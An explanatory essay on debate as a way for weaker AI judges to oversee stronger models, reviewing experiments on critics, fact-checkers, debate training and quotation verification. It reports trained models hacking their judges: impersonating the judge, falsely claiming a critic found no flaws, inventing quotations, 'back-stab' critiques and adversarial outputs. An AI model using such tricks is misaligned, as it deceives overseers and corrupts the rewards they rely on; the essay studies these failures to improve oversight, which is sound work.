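The same answer should influence a weaker judge more. The 8B judge started at 81.4% accuracy, or odds of 4.4 to 1. One "no" lowers the odds to about 0.6 to 1, so this judge should switch. If it always did so, its error rate would fall from 18.6% to 13.7%. A mediocre checker therefore helps a judge that is often wrong, but it barely helps one that is almost always right, unless that judge can tell which debates are close and use its checks only on those.

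Irrelevant checks do harm in a different way. Suppose the judge asks whether the Confederacy kept control of the passes, and the text confirms that it did. A "yes" is equally likely whether the blockade strengthened the Compact or weakened it, so the odds shouldn't move. The dishonest debater gains only if the judge counts the confirmation as evidence for their side. Before using a check, a judge should ask whether the answer would depend on who is right, because many statements in a debate would be true either way.

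The follow-up experiments support the idea that the facts were not the main problem. When Maiorino showed the same questions and answers to a judge as a neutral table, in a fresh context, much of the harm disappeared. Empty rounds of questioning, which gave the judge no information, raised its error rate by 1.6 points. He suspects that the conversational format matters, or that the judge becomes committed to a line of questioning once it has begun. If that's right, a simple remedy is to have one copy of the model ask the questions and another give the verdict.

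People can also misuse checks. In an experiment on human oversight, participants researched an AI system's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

The guarantee that a check can't hurt doesn't account for the cost of the check. It also holds only if the judge knows the checker's error rates on the claims the judge asks about, not just on a standard test.

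A judge who accepts a claim only if it passes every check can make too many checks as well as too few, even with accurate error rates. Suppose a true claim passes each check 95% of the time and a false claim passes 60% of the time. Then 13% of false claims pass four checks, and only 74% of true claims pass six, so a judge who wants to accept at most 10% of false claims and at least 75% of true ones has to make exactly five. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) derives general conditions of this kind for a person who questions an AI model about a claim. Each extra check lowers the guaranteed limit on wrong acceptances, but it also lowers the guaranteed share of true claims accepted.

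The same analysis supports checking small pieces. With a fixed amount of effort, several local checks can meet both targets where a single check of the whole claim misses one. The local checks have to be easy enough that the reviewer rarely gets them wrong, because there are more of them and each gets less effort.

### When a critic helps the judge

In many tasks, the judge can trace a program or test a rule itself, so it needs no outside checker. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* studied what a critic adds in such tasks. A strong model, the proposer, answers a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A critic, a copy of the same model, says whether it agrees and why. After further speeches from both, a weaker judge from the same model family decides whether the answer is correct. The paper compares this setup with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its answer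 without a critic.

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako, two of the May paper's three authors, had found no meaningful benefit from debate in a similar experiment with smaller models. The May paper found large gains for three pairs of models and none for the other two. In June, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added three mathematics experiments. The scores below are macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. A perfect score is 1. In the last column, the judge saw only the problem and the answer.

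| Task | Proposer and critic / judge | Debate | Consultancy | Answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.906 | 0.766 | 0.719 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.773 | 0.615 | 0.621 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.833 | 0.692 | 0.661 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.791 | 0.777 | 0.789 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.739 | 0.741 | 0.729 |
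| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.690 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.746 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.541 | 0.625 |

Elasky and colleagues compare debate with consultancy and count five successes in eight. The mathematics results look less impressive in light of the last column. The gpt-oss judge gained 6 points over consultancy but scored no better than when it just read the answer. The weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, did 5 points worse with a debate than without one. In these cases, a one-sided defence misled the judge, and adding a critic at best corrected the error. The gains in logic, and for the larger Qwen pair in code, appear in both comparisons.

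A reader raised two good objections to the June post. One was that macro-F1 gives higher scores to judges that accept and reject equally often. If half the answers are correct, a judge that guesses at random scores 0.50 when it accepts half of all answers but only about 0.40 when it accepts 90%. Judges accept more answers in consultancy, so debate could score higher without making them more accurate. Elasky and colleagues replied with a calculation for the larger Qwen pair in code, where the judge accepted 79% of answers after debate and 86% after consultancy. Random guessing at those rates would produce a gap of about 1 point, but the actual gap was 14 points.

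They also used Youden's J, which is the margin 1 − a − b calculated for the judge's verdict on the whole answer, so random guessing scores zero. Debate increased it significantly in all five successful cases. For the larger Qwen pair in code, the increase works out to about 0.29, which is large for a measure with a maximum of 1.

The other objection was that this isn't really adversarial debate, because the critic can agree with the proposer and nobody has to defend a lie. The reader called it a "scaffolded grader", and Elasky and colleagues accept that their version isn't adversarial. The results are therefore better evidence about the value of a second opinion than about what happens when a capable model tries to deceive the judge.

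The successes and failures in the May paper differed in whether the critic could classify answers better than the judge could alone. The critic in every pair was better at checking answers than at producing them, as models usually are, so this couldn't explain why only some judges benefited. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge at classifying answers, and the smaller Qwen critic was less than a point better than its judge, so neither could help its judge much. Five pairs of models is a small basis for a rule, as the paper concedes, and the critic's advantage is hard to separate from general capability.

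Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Leaving out the later speeches hardly changed the scores, and in the successful pairs the judge reached the same verdict without them 94–99% of the time. Adding a second consultant to match the extra computation didn't close the gap for the larger Qwen pair. If the aim is only to label answers, a single independent critique takes much less computation than a full debate.

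### Checking a claim or taking it as testimony

An example from an earlier version of the post by Elasky and colleagues shows what a useful critic does. The problem asks for a tree with n nodes in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to s. The proposer's program rejects a request only if s is less than n. But the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1, which occurs when all the other nodes are attached directly to one central node. With three nodes, the central node's subtree has size 3 and the other two have size 1, for a total of 5.

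Without a critic, the judge accepted the program. It retraced the sample inputs and one trivial case, and wrote out a table of checks that looked thorough, but none of them tested whether the program's lower limit was right. The critic pointed to the star and suggested trying n = 3 and s = 3, which the program should reject but doesn't. The judge then derived the correct minimum itself, traced that input and rejected the program.

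In another case, the critic was just as helpful, but the judge still got it wrong. The proposer's formula was correct for every n from 1 upwards but failed at n = 0, as the critic said. The judge rejected the objection with high confidence after writing a table of checks in which the program handled n = 0 as a special case. The program has no such special case. When n = 0, its loop doesn't run, a variable keeps its starting value of 1, and the program prints 4. Running the program once with n = 0 would have shown that the critic was right.

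The two transcripts reflect a wider pattern. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* examines how often judges who reached a correct verdict had done any working of their own.

| Judge | Consultancy | Answer alone | Debate | Critic's first message only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 99% | 94% | 98% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (logic) | 88% | 78% | 91% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (logic) | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
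| gpt-oss-20B (code) | 82% | 67% | 31% | 16% |
| Qwen3-4B (code) | 67% | 61% | 53% | 25% |

The first three judges kept working things out for themselves when a critic was present. The last two did less of this and mostly summarised what the critic had said. They weighed how believable the critic's claims were, even though the critic had given them something they could test. Adding a critic can therefore lead judges like these to form an opinion where they would otherwise have checked.

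Judges that do some working can still check poorly. The June version reports the share of cases the judges identified correctly (their recall), separately for when the critic was right and when it was wrong. Qwen3.5-35B, one of the diligent judges, had a recall of 88% when the critic was right and 47% when it was wrong. For gpt-oss-20B, the figures were 90% and 56%. Questions that fool the critic are probably harder, which explains some of the drop. The judge and critic also come from the same family and may share blind spots. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of what looks like judging is "rubber stamping", even though the prompts told the judges to verify the answer independently.

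If they're right, the critic is effectively the checker in these experiments, and the judge adopts the critic's errors. That works well as long as the critic is honest and better than the judge, but debate was supposed to cover cases where nobody can count on the critic's honesty.

Mathematics adds a further difficulty because models in pilot debates often reached the correct final answer through steps that made no sense, even on olympiad problems published too recently for them to have memorised. A critic can therefore be right about a bad step without settling whether the final answer is right. This can mislead the judge, as with the passes held by the Confederacy. Elasky and colleagues suggest grading each step against a rubric instead of only the final answer.

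### People learned from debates that confused some models

Two studies from October 2026 tested judges who could rely only on the arguments. In the first, Carro and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Human judges chose between two statements before and after reading the debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Other participants questioned a single AI that argued for one assigned answer, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

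The 16-point gain probably overstates how much debate helped. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right at first and 53 afterwards. That group started well below the 50% expected from guessing, and if people guess twice, their accuracy will tend to move back towards 50% with or without a debate. The final 57.6% is not clearly above chance on its own. Including the people who read a debate before discussing it in a group brings the figure to 61.3%, which is more convincing but still far from reliable supervision.

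Confidence was somewhat informative. Only about a quarter of people rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, and 75% of them were right. A developer who can check only a few verdicts could accept the high-confidence ones and use its checks on the others, as long as an error rate of one in four is tolerable in the unchecked verdicts.

The effect of debate varied among the AI judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, about the level of guessing. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief about the general topic, debate didn't correct the belief, and accuracy went from 13.1% to 8.1%. That last result may partly reflect instruction-following, since the prompt told the model both to adopt the belief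 and to give it up for sufficiently good reasons.

Carro and colleagues think debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information, and less when the judge has to revise a belief. The commercial models had probably been trained on many of these facts, so debate could add little to what they knew and could make their answers less accurate. The results on the invented continents fit this explanation, since no judge could know anything about them in advance and the 70B judge was nearly always right after reading a debate.

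### When both sides keep to the facts

A perfect fact-checker would have been little help to the judges in the second study. Liu and colleagues, who measured how much rhetorical tricks sway people, told their AI debaters to stick to the facts of a detective story and compete only over what the facts meant. One debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, chosen because earlier readers had found that suspect the most plausible. If the judge had looked up each factual statement in the story, both sides' statements should have proved accurate. Checking quotations is also little help when debaters disagree only about what the facts mean.

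With no false facts to catch, people did little better than chance overall. They were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when that debater spoke second. Liu and colleagues interpret the difference as an effect of speaking order. They may be right, but there were only four stories, and the culprit's accuser always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two. The stories in which the accuser spoke first may simply have been easier.

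Noticing a trick seemed to help. Only 88 people correctly said which side's arguments were slanted, and 48% of them chose that side, compared with 63% of the others. Among the 242 people who explained their verdict, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on things like motive or opportunity.

People chose for themselves what to focus on, and some stories may have contained more decisive physical evidence than others, so the result does not establish that judges should be pointed to the physical evidence. Liu and colleagues propose, but have not yet tested, having judges go through a checklist of evidence, logic and replies to counterarguments before they decide.

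## Training debaters against a fixed AI judge

Nobody had trained the debaters in those experiments to beat their judge. Training is the harder test because it makes a model repeat whatever earned a reward, even if the judge gave that reward by mistake. The judge is usually *frozen*, meaning its weights stay the same while the debaters' weights change, so any systematic error it starts with lasts throughout training. The model writes several answers to each question, the judge scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This can reinforce answers that exploit the judge's error even if the model has no information about it.

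Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied which error a model exploits first. For each of a list of known tricks, they multiplied how often the starting model produces it by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. In all 12 main runs where the model learned to exploit the judge, it started with the trick that had the highest product. With 256 answers per training step, a trick that appears in 2% of answers and that the judge wrongly accepts 60% of the time would earn about three undeserved rewards per step, and more as it becomes common. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where a successful trick is often the only answer in its group that earns a reward. These are also the problems for which developers most want an AI judge.

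Anyone who watches only the rewards can mistake the result for progress. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics with a larger Qwen model as the judge. Over 150 steps, the share of test answers the judge accepted rose from 69% to 90%, while the share that were correct went from 61% to 59%. When the same training rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by about 5 points. The mistakes the judge accepted were often ordinary. In one, the model correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added these up to 31 instead of 41, and an even larger judge also accepted the answer.

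Wang found that better judges are fooled to a lesser degree, but a better judge may only change what the model learns. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained against judges that reason before answering learned to score well by producing adversarial outputs. These outputs also scored well on a popular benchmark that uses a different strong judge.

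### Eight votes for a wrong answer

An opponent might help the judge by pointing out a debater's tricks. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first debate training that made a judge more accurate. It used reading-comprehension questions and assigned each debater a side. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a test from August 2026 in which the model chooses its own answer, which is closer to how a developer would use debate.

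Alice, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, solves competition mathematics problems. The judge, a frozen copy of the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, decides whether her final answer is right. On its own, the judge solves about 67% of the problems. Alice starts training slightly below that rate but soon exceeds it. The judge votes eight times on each solution, and Alice's reward is the share of votes she wins. In the debate version, Bob, the same model with a different prompt, writes a critique before the vote and is rewarded with the remaining share. If six of the eight votes go to Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.

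Every problem has a known answer, which the researchers used only for measurement, except in one comparison run that rewarded Alice for true answers directly. They tracked the judge with the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC):

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, TN the number of wrong answers it rejects, FP the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN the number of right answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0, and the score is positive exactly when a + b is below 1. A made-up example with 1,000 answers, 700 of them right, shows how hacking changes the score.

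| Stage | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Alice's average reward | Judge's accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before hacking | 630 of 700 | 90 of 300 | 0.72 | 84% | 0.61 |
| After hacking | 690 of 700 | 240 of 300 | 0.93 | 75% | 0.33 |

Alice's mathematics is the same in both rows. A judge that accepted everything would be 70% accurate, but its MCC would be zero, so MCC is a better warning sign than accuracy.

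Without Bob, training went much as in the table. Alice's reward kept rising, but her true accuracy peaked early and then declined, and the judge's MCC fell steadily. She learned to write comments as if she were the judge or an imaginary Bob. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

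One of Alice's late solutions concerns a boss who puts letters 1 to 9 on a secretary's pile in order during the day, while the secretary types from the top. The problem asks how many typing orders are possible after lunch, given that letter 8 has already been typed. Alice wrongly assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch, so she counted only the ways to choose which of the first seven letters remain, and answered 2⁷ = 128. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or the boss may deliver it at any point in the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possible orders instead of one, and the total is 704.

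Alice also wrote in the solution that Bob could find no flaws, although this version had no Bob, and that the judge would find the logic clean. The judge accepted the answer, 128. Its explanation put letter 9 last in the typing order, but Alice had put it first, so the judge hadn't followed the argument it approved.

The eight votes couldn't prevent this, because they all came from one model reading the same text, and repetition doesn't correct systematic errors.

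### Where the 45% comes from

With Bob in the game, the judge's MCC held up for much longer, and Alice's accuracy peaked slightly higher and then levelled off instead of falling.

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge without Bob | 72.6% |
| Judge with Bob | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Kenton and colleagues summarise this as a recovery of 45% of the gap, which is debate's gain over the baseline divided by the gain from true answers:

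(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 0.45.

This figure is uncertain because it's a ratio of two small differences, and the 77.30% for true answers comes from a single training run. If the ceiling were actually 75.85%, the lower end of its 95% interval, debate would have recovered 66% of the gap. The paper puts the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but acknowledges that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent. If four answers carry only as much information as one, a rough calculation lowers the probability to about 93%.

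The more useful result is that the debate run's accuracy stayed close to its peak as training continued, because a developer without the true answers can't tell when the peak arrives. Only someone who knew the answers could have reliably stopped the baseline at its peak of 72.6%.

Some of that stability may come from slower training. To keep the two-player training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only about half of each batch trained Alice. By any given step, she had much less practice at everything, including fooling the judge. A baseline trained just as slowly would show how much of the delay came from this. Slower training alone doesn't obviously explain the higher peak, though. Alice's late solutions in debate also lacked the impersonation that had taken over the baseline, although she still relied on mathematical shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem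 flawed.

Bob often did what the theory requires of him. In one debate late in training, Alice tried to find the smallest value of an expression using a condition that was necessary but not sufficient. Bob replied in a few sentences that no positive numbers could produce her value, and the judge ruled against her.

The rewards also overrode the players' instructions. When the researchers told Alice to give convincing wrong answers, she stopped doing so during training and ended up about as accurate as usual. They call this a relatively mild test, because a prompt is easier to unlearn than a habit acquired in training. Less welcome was that Bob also stopped following his standard prompt, which told him to act as an honest broker and confirm correct solutions. He often conceded early in training, but by the end he rarely did, and he argued just like a Bob prompted to attack.

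### Keeping Bob to 150 words

In preliminary runs without a length limit, Bob learned to write much longer critiques, which the judge tended to favour, and he won on almost every problem. A blog post by the same team, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, reports that Alice's accuracy collapsed in these runs.

The team fixed this with a word limit on critiques and a penalty that grew with every excess word. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words gave similar accuracy, though at 150 Bob used more bold text and occasionally dominated the game. Alice's solutions had no word limit. Because the unrestricted runs failed, Kenton and colleagues treat judge hacking as the default result of debate training.

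A word limit prevents tricks that rely on length, but it also stops Bob from pointing out a subtle error that takes 300 words to explain. Developers also can't learn from it which restraint the next judge will need. Because the researchers had true answers to compare with, they could see that the unrestricted game was failing. On a task without true answers, a Bob who wins nearly every debate might look like a very good critic.

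The blog post partly defends Bob's behaviour on the grounds that only Alice's first answer matters after training, so he may lie as long as his attacks improve her answers. The team compares him to a defence attorney who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty, but admits that he fell short of this ideal by using capital letters and demanding that the judge find a "catastrophic" flaw. Bob also has a built-in advantage, because he can fit his critique to Alice's solution, while she has to write a solution that will survive any critique he makes.

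Giving Alice a rebuttal reduces that advantage. It helped when the judge was weak but made no difference with the normal judge. The researchers weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. The baseline then hacked the judge faster. Adding Bob slowed the decline in the judge's MCC, and adding Alice's rebuttal slowed it further, so that her accuracy nearly matched her accuracy with the normal judge when Bob was present but she had no rebuttal.

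The arguments were less reassuring. Against the weak judge, Bob mostly bluffed, inventing quotations or claiming that Alice had misread the problem. Alice resorted to capital letters and accusations in her rebuttals. Even so, the judge focused more on the mathematics when it saw a rebuttal. A plausible reason is that Alice can point out an invented quotation, which a judge limited to fifty words is unlikely to check for itself.

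Another experiment suggests that Bob's honesty wouldn't have been enough. With Alice frozen and the true answers available, Bob learned fairly well to tell right solutions from wrong ones. But when the researchers rewarded him for getting the judge to the right verdict, he improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from or too hard to change.

### Critics that reject everything

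A different team ran a similar experiment in 2026, and the judge became less accurate during debate training. Copies of Qwen3-30B debated competition problems from a public dataset, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B judged the debates. In the longer version of the experiment, Alice proposed a solution, Bob criticised it, Alice replied, and Bob spoke last. After about 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy dropped sharply, mainly because it began rejecting correct solutions.

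Bob had learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotional language, whatever its quality. He had also learned to call the solution correct in his first critique and then denounce it in his final speech, when Alice could no longer answer. The team calls this a "back-stab". The same pattern appeared more slowly when the judge was as capable as the debaters.

Alice's solutions nevertheless kept improving. This can happen because a + b can stay below 1 even when the judge is very inaccurate. If the judge accepts 15% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones, a right solution still earns three times as much reward on average as a wrong one. With the weaker judge, Alice's final accuracy was between that of a model trained without Bob and that of one trained on true answers. These results come from a single run of each version, and the team had put more effort into the debate prompts than into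 the baseline prompts.

Both experiments show that debate can improve Alice's answers, but their results differ on how it affects the judge. Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model could already solve most of the easier dataset, and they think this is why the other team weakened it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues' model had more left to learn about both solving problems and criticising solutions, so honest improvement could earn more reward than tricks. The other team blames the rules of its game, which always rewarded Bob for a rejection and gave him the last word.

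The rules can't be the whole explanation, because Kenton's Bob also earned more from every rejection and spoke last in the main experiment. The word limit seems a likelier explanation. A turn of 768 tokens can hold more than 500 words, several times Kenton's loosest limit, and the preliminary runs without a limit failed similarly. But the experiments also differed in their judges, models and data, so nobody can yet say which difference mattered.

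### Four cells out of thirty-six

In text debates, it is unclear whether an opponent helps by exposing false claims or in some other way. A game with images can separate these possibilities because all the evidence in it is true. The 2018 paper that proposed debate included a small game of this kind. Two programs saw a handwritten digit, and one named it correctly while the other named a wrong digit. They took turns revealing single pixels to a judge that could see nothing else. The judge had learned to read digits from random pixels and was right 59% of the time when it saw six random pixels. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest one won 89% of the time.

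That experiment compared debate only with random pixels. A remake published in August 2026 also compares it with consultancy, in which a single program names the class and picks all the evidence. The remake divides each image into 36 cells and shows the judge four of them. It uses digits, clothing and photographs, each in a raw version and a "whitened" version, in which no simple linear rule can tell the classes apart. The programs search every possible move, so they play perfectly against the judge.

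In the debate version, Alice names a class, Bob tries to lower the judge's confidence in it, and each chooses two cells. The main measure is how often Alice names the true class, because a developer would use her answer. The table gives the results for a frozen judge that had learned from random cells.

| Images | Average over all sets of cells | Consultant | Debate | Classifier that sees the full image |
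|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% | 99.2% |
| Digits, whitened | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% | 99.7% |
| Clothing | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% | 90.5% |
| Clothing, whitened | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% | 97.0% |
| Photographs | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% | 70.9% |
| Photographs, whitened | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% | 69.6% |

The consultant does badly even though it can't show anything false. There are 58,905 ways to choose four cells out of 36, and for many images a perfect search finds at least one that makes the judge very confident in a wrong class. In a debate, Alice controls only two of the cells, and Bob picks the other two to spoil any misleading pattern. Debate therefore beats consultancy by 5 to 23 percentage points.

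This is less impressive when compared with the first column of results, which averages the judge's outputs over every possible set of four cells, with no debater choosing them. Debate does slightly better than this average on three of the six kinds of image and worse on the other three. If Bob's cells exposed errors that the judge couldn't detect by itself, debate should clearly beat the average. Debate mostly just stops Alice from finding the rare sets of cells that make the judge judge wrongly.

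### Turning down the search

The remake also used *quantilizing* to vary how hard the programs search. A quantilizer ranks the options by score and picks at random from the top fraction, whereas an ordinary optimiser picks the option with the highest score. If the consultant chooses from the top 1% of its 58,905 sets, it picks at random from the best 589. No set is then more than 100 times as likely to be picked as under purely random choice, so the expected harm from misleading sets is at most 100 times what random choice would cause. At 100% the consultant chooses at random from all the sets, and its best guess is the average in the table.

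As the consultant searched harder, accuracy with the consultant fell almost steadily on every kind of image, by 3 points on raw digits and by 23 on whitened ones, while accuracy with debate stayed roughly flat. At its best setting, with both players equally strong, debate beat the random consultant by at most 2.9 points. So in this game, a developer who made the consultant search less would get most of the benefit of adding an opponent. The slower learning rate in Kenton's debate runs might have had a similar effect.

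This depends on random evidence being informative. Four random patches of a photograph often give some idea of what it shows, but a question about a novel's plot can rarely be answered from four random lines. Where random evidence is useless, searching less hard makes the consultant unhelpful, and an opponent may be more useful.

The experimenters then trained the judge on the games, with the true class as its target. Once the judge could also see which class Alice had named, debate's advantage disappeared. On digits, consultancy reached 94.4% and the best debate 94.1%. On whitened clothing, one form of debate beat consultancy by less than a point. The trained judge had learned to accept Alice's stated class most of the time, but to reject false claims often enough that she gained nothing by lying. Mixing up which player had revealed which cell made little difference.

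Researchers disagree about whether a trained judge is a fair test of debate. The 2018 paper argued against training the judge together with the debaters, because that requires knowing the truth, which debate is supposed to find out. The later experimenters reply that the proofs assume a judge limited only by its computing power, so if debate beats consultancy only when the judge is naive, it works for a different reason than the proofs give. Both points seem right. A real judge probably can't learn from true answers on the questions that matter most, so it is still useful if debate keeps a naive judge from being misled. But evidence that it does so shouldn't count as evidence that debate works as the proofs describe.

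The image game also barely tests the advantage of debate shown in the proofs, because four cells of a picture contain no long computation for the debaters to break up. When the experimenters let the debaters attach one-bit messages to the cells, as a minimal kind of argument, accuracy barely changed.

An attempt to train models on the theorists' own protocol, prover-estimator debate, went worse. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models of one billion parameters to debate about long passages, with larger models deciding the leaf claims by majority vote. The players either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play. Guan and Hou argue that small scale isn't the only cause, which is hard to establish with models this small. But the experiment shows that a protocol can have an honest equilibrium that ordinary training doesn't reach.

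### Whether Bob has to learn

If Bob, the opponent, mainly keeps Alice away from the judge's worst errors, a fixed critic might be enough, and it couldn't learn to hack the judge. The evidence on this is mixed. Kenton and colleagues found that fixed critics did no better than the baseline without Bob, so they consider it essential to train him alongside Alice.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, found no measurable benefit from a stronger Bob. It used a cheaper substitute for training, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker judge scored every pair. Selecting the highest-scoring solutions simulated training Alice, and selecting the most damaging critiques simulated training Bob. On programming problems, selecting the solutions that the judge scored highest without a critic lowered accuracy. Adding a critic fixed this,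 but selecting the most damaging critique had no detectable further benefit in 28 questions. Adding a rebuttal helped on programming problems and visual puzzles but hurt on formal proofs.

The stand-in starts afresh on every question, whereas in real training Alice carries tricks from one question to the next. This difference may explain the conflict. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of their problems, the skill of convincing the judge transferred to new problems better than the skill of solving them. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every question, whereas mathematics has to be learned piece by piece. A fixed critic may catch the errors a model happens to make but miss a trick that Alice has perfected over thousands of questions.

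A trained Bob is less dangerous if he can't win by persuasion. In *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the critic names one specific error and an outside checker tests it. The critic gets the reward if the checker confirms the error, and otherwise the writer does, so the critic gains nothing by using capital letters or calling a flaw "catastrophic". On short biographies, the writer's factual accuracy reached 88.9% with 76,800 checks during training, compared with 86.7% and 438,949 checks for a method that checks every fact. Trained critics worked better than fixed ones in these experiments.

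This removes the weak judge's opinion from the game, so the outcome depends entirely on the checker, which in the biography task compared each claim with Wikipedia. A critic trained this way earns a reward whenever the checker rejects a true statement, so with enough training it should learn to look for gaps and mistakes in Wikipedia as well as in the biographies.

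## Tests of retrieval when the sources are contaminated

A checker can correctly compare a statement with a Wikipedia article and still give the wrong answer because the article is wrong or incomplete, and a critic can exploit this. A lookup might check that the quoted words appear in the source, that the source supports the claim, or that the source is right, and these are separate tests.

Suppose Bob, still arguing for Bali, tells the judge that the traveller will have a passport in two weeks. He quotes "expedited applications take two weeks" from the passport office's website. Those words are on the page, so he passes the first test, but he fails the other two. The full sentence is "Expedited applications take two weeks from the date of your appointment", and the next free appointment is a month away, so the page doesn't support his claim. The page is also out of date, since the office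 now takes six weeks after the appointment.

A simple program can run the first test almost perfectly. The second requires reading comprehension, and the third requires knowledge that may not be in the source. The model that answered yes-or-no queries about the invented continents was attempting the second test.

### A program that matched quotations

The best-known quotation checker comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Two copies of a strong model read a science-fiction story and argued for opposite answers to a question about it. The judge, a person or another model, never saw the story. Debaters marked their quotations, and a program searched the story for each one, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. The judge saw each marked quotation labelled as verified or unverified and was told to trust only the verified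 ones.

| What the judge had | Human judges | GPT-4-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

The consultants had the same quotation tool, so the tool alone can't explain debate's success. For the model judge, a consultant with verified quotations added only 6 points, and an opponent added another 22. The likely reason is that the tool checks only whether quotations are genuine, so a consultant can pick those that favour the wrong answer and leave out the rest. Khan and colleagues read every case that the human judges got wrong, and found that in 74% of the failed consultancies the judge had been unable to get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. In a debate, the opponent can quote the missing passage.

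In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations. In 26%, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations, for instance because it followed from the story as a whole and no single sentence stated it.

Quotations clearly helped, though. The model judge did best when debaters could only quote, worse when they could both quote and argue, and worst when they could only argue. So the debaters' own arguments tended to help the liar. Model judges also sometimes accepted unverified quotations despite the instruction not to.

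The program couldn't catch a quotation cut short to reverse its meaning. If a story contained the sentence "Nobody believed that the captain was a spy", a debater could quote "the captain was a spy" and the program would verify it. Holland and colleagues point out that even debaters who quote completely and accurately can choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order.

The third test never came up, because a story is right by definition about its own events. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to settings where debaters can give the judge verified evidence. They expect that a liar could otherwise invent a whole alternative story.

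Later results suggest that the hidden text mattered a great deal. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) compared debate with letting a weaker judge answer alone. On tasks other than reading with a hidden article, debate helped slightly or not at all. Khan and colleagues had seen something similar in earlier trials, where GPT-4 both debated and judged questions from ten standard tests with no hidden text. On nine of the ten, it did worse than when it just answered. Much of the 2024 gain therefore seems to come from debaters passing trustworthy text to a judge who lacked it.

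*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19, which no single text can settle. Human judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate, and AI judges given human personas were right 78.5% of the time. The questions are too different for a direct comparison with the 88% above, but the COVID-19 claims are closer to what a developer would want to check.

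### Two debaters with different search tools

In *Tool-MAD* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026), one debater searches a fixed collection of Wikipedia articles and the other searches the live web. Each gets three documents per query and decides whether they support a claim, refute it or leave it open. After reading the other's answer, each can rewrite its query and search again. In one case, early queries about the baseball player Mel Ott returned only single-season figures, and a rewritten query returned his career total of 1,860 runs batted in. The debate is cooperative, since neither debater has to defend an assigned side and the prompt asks them to reach a consensus.

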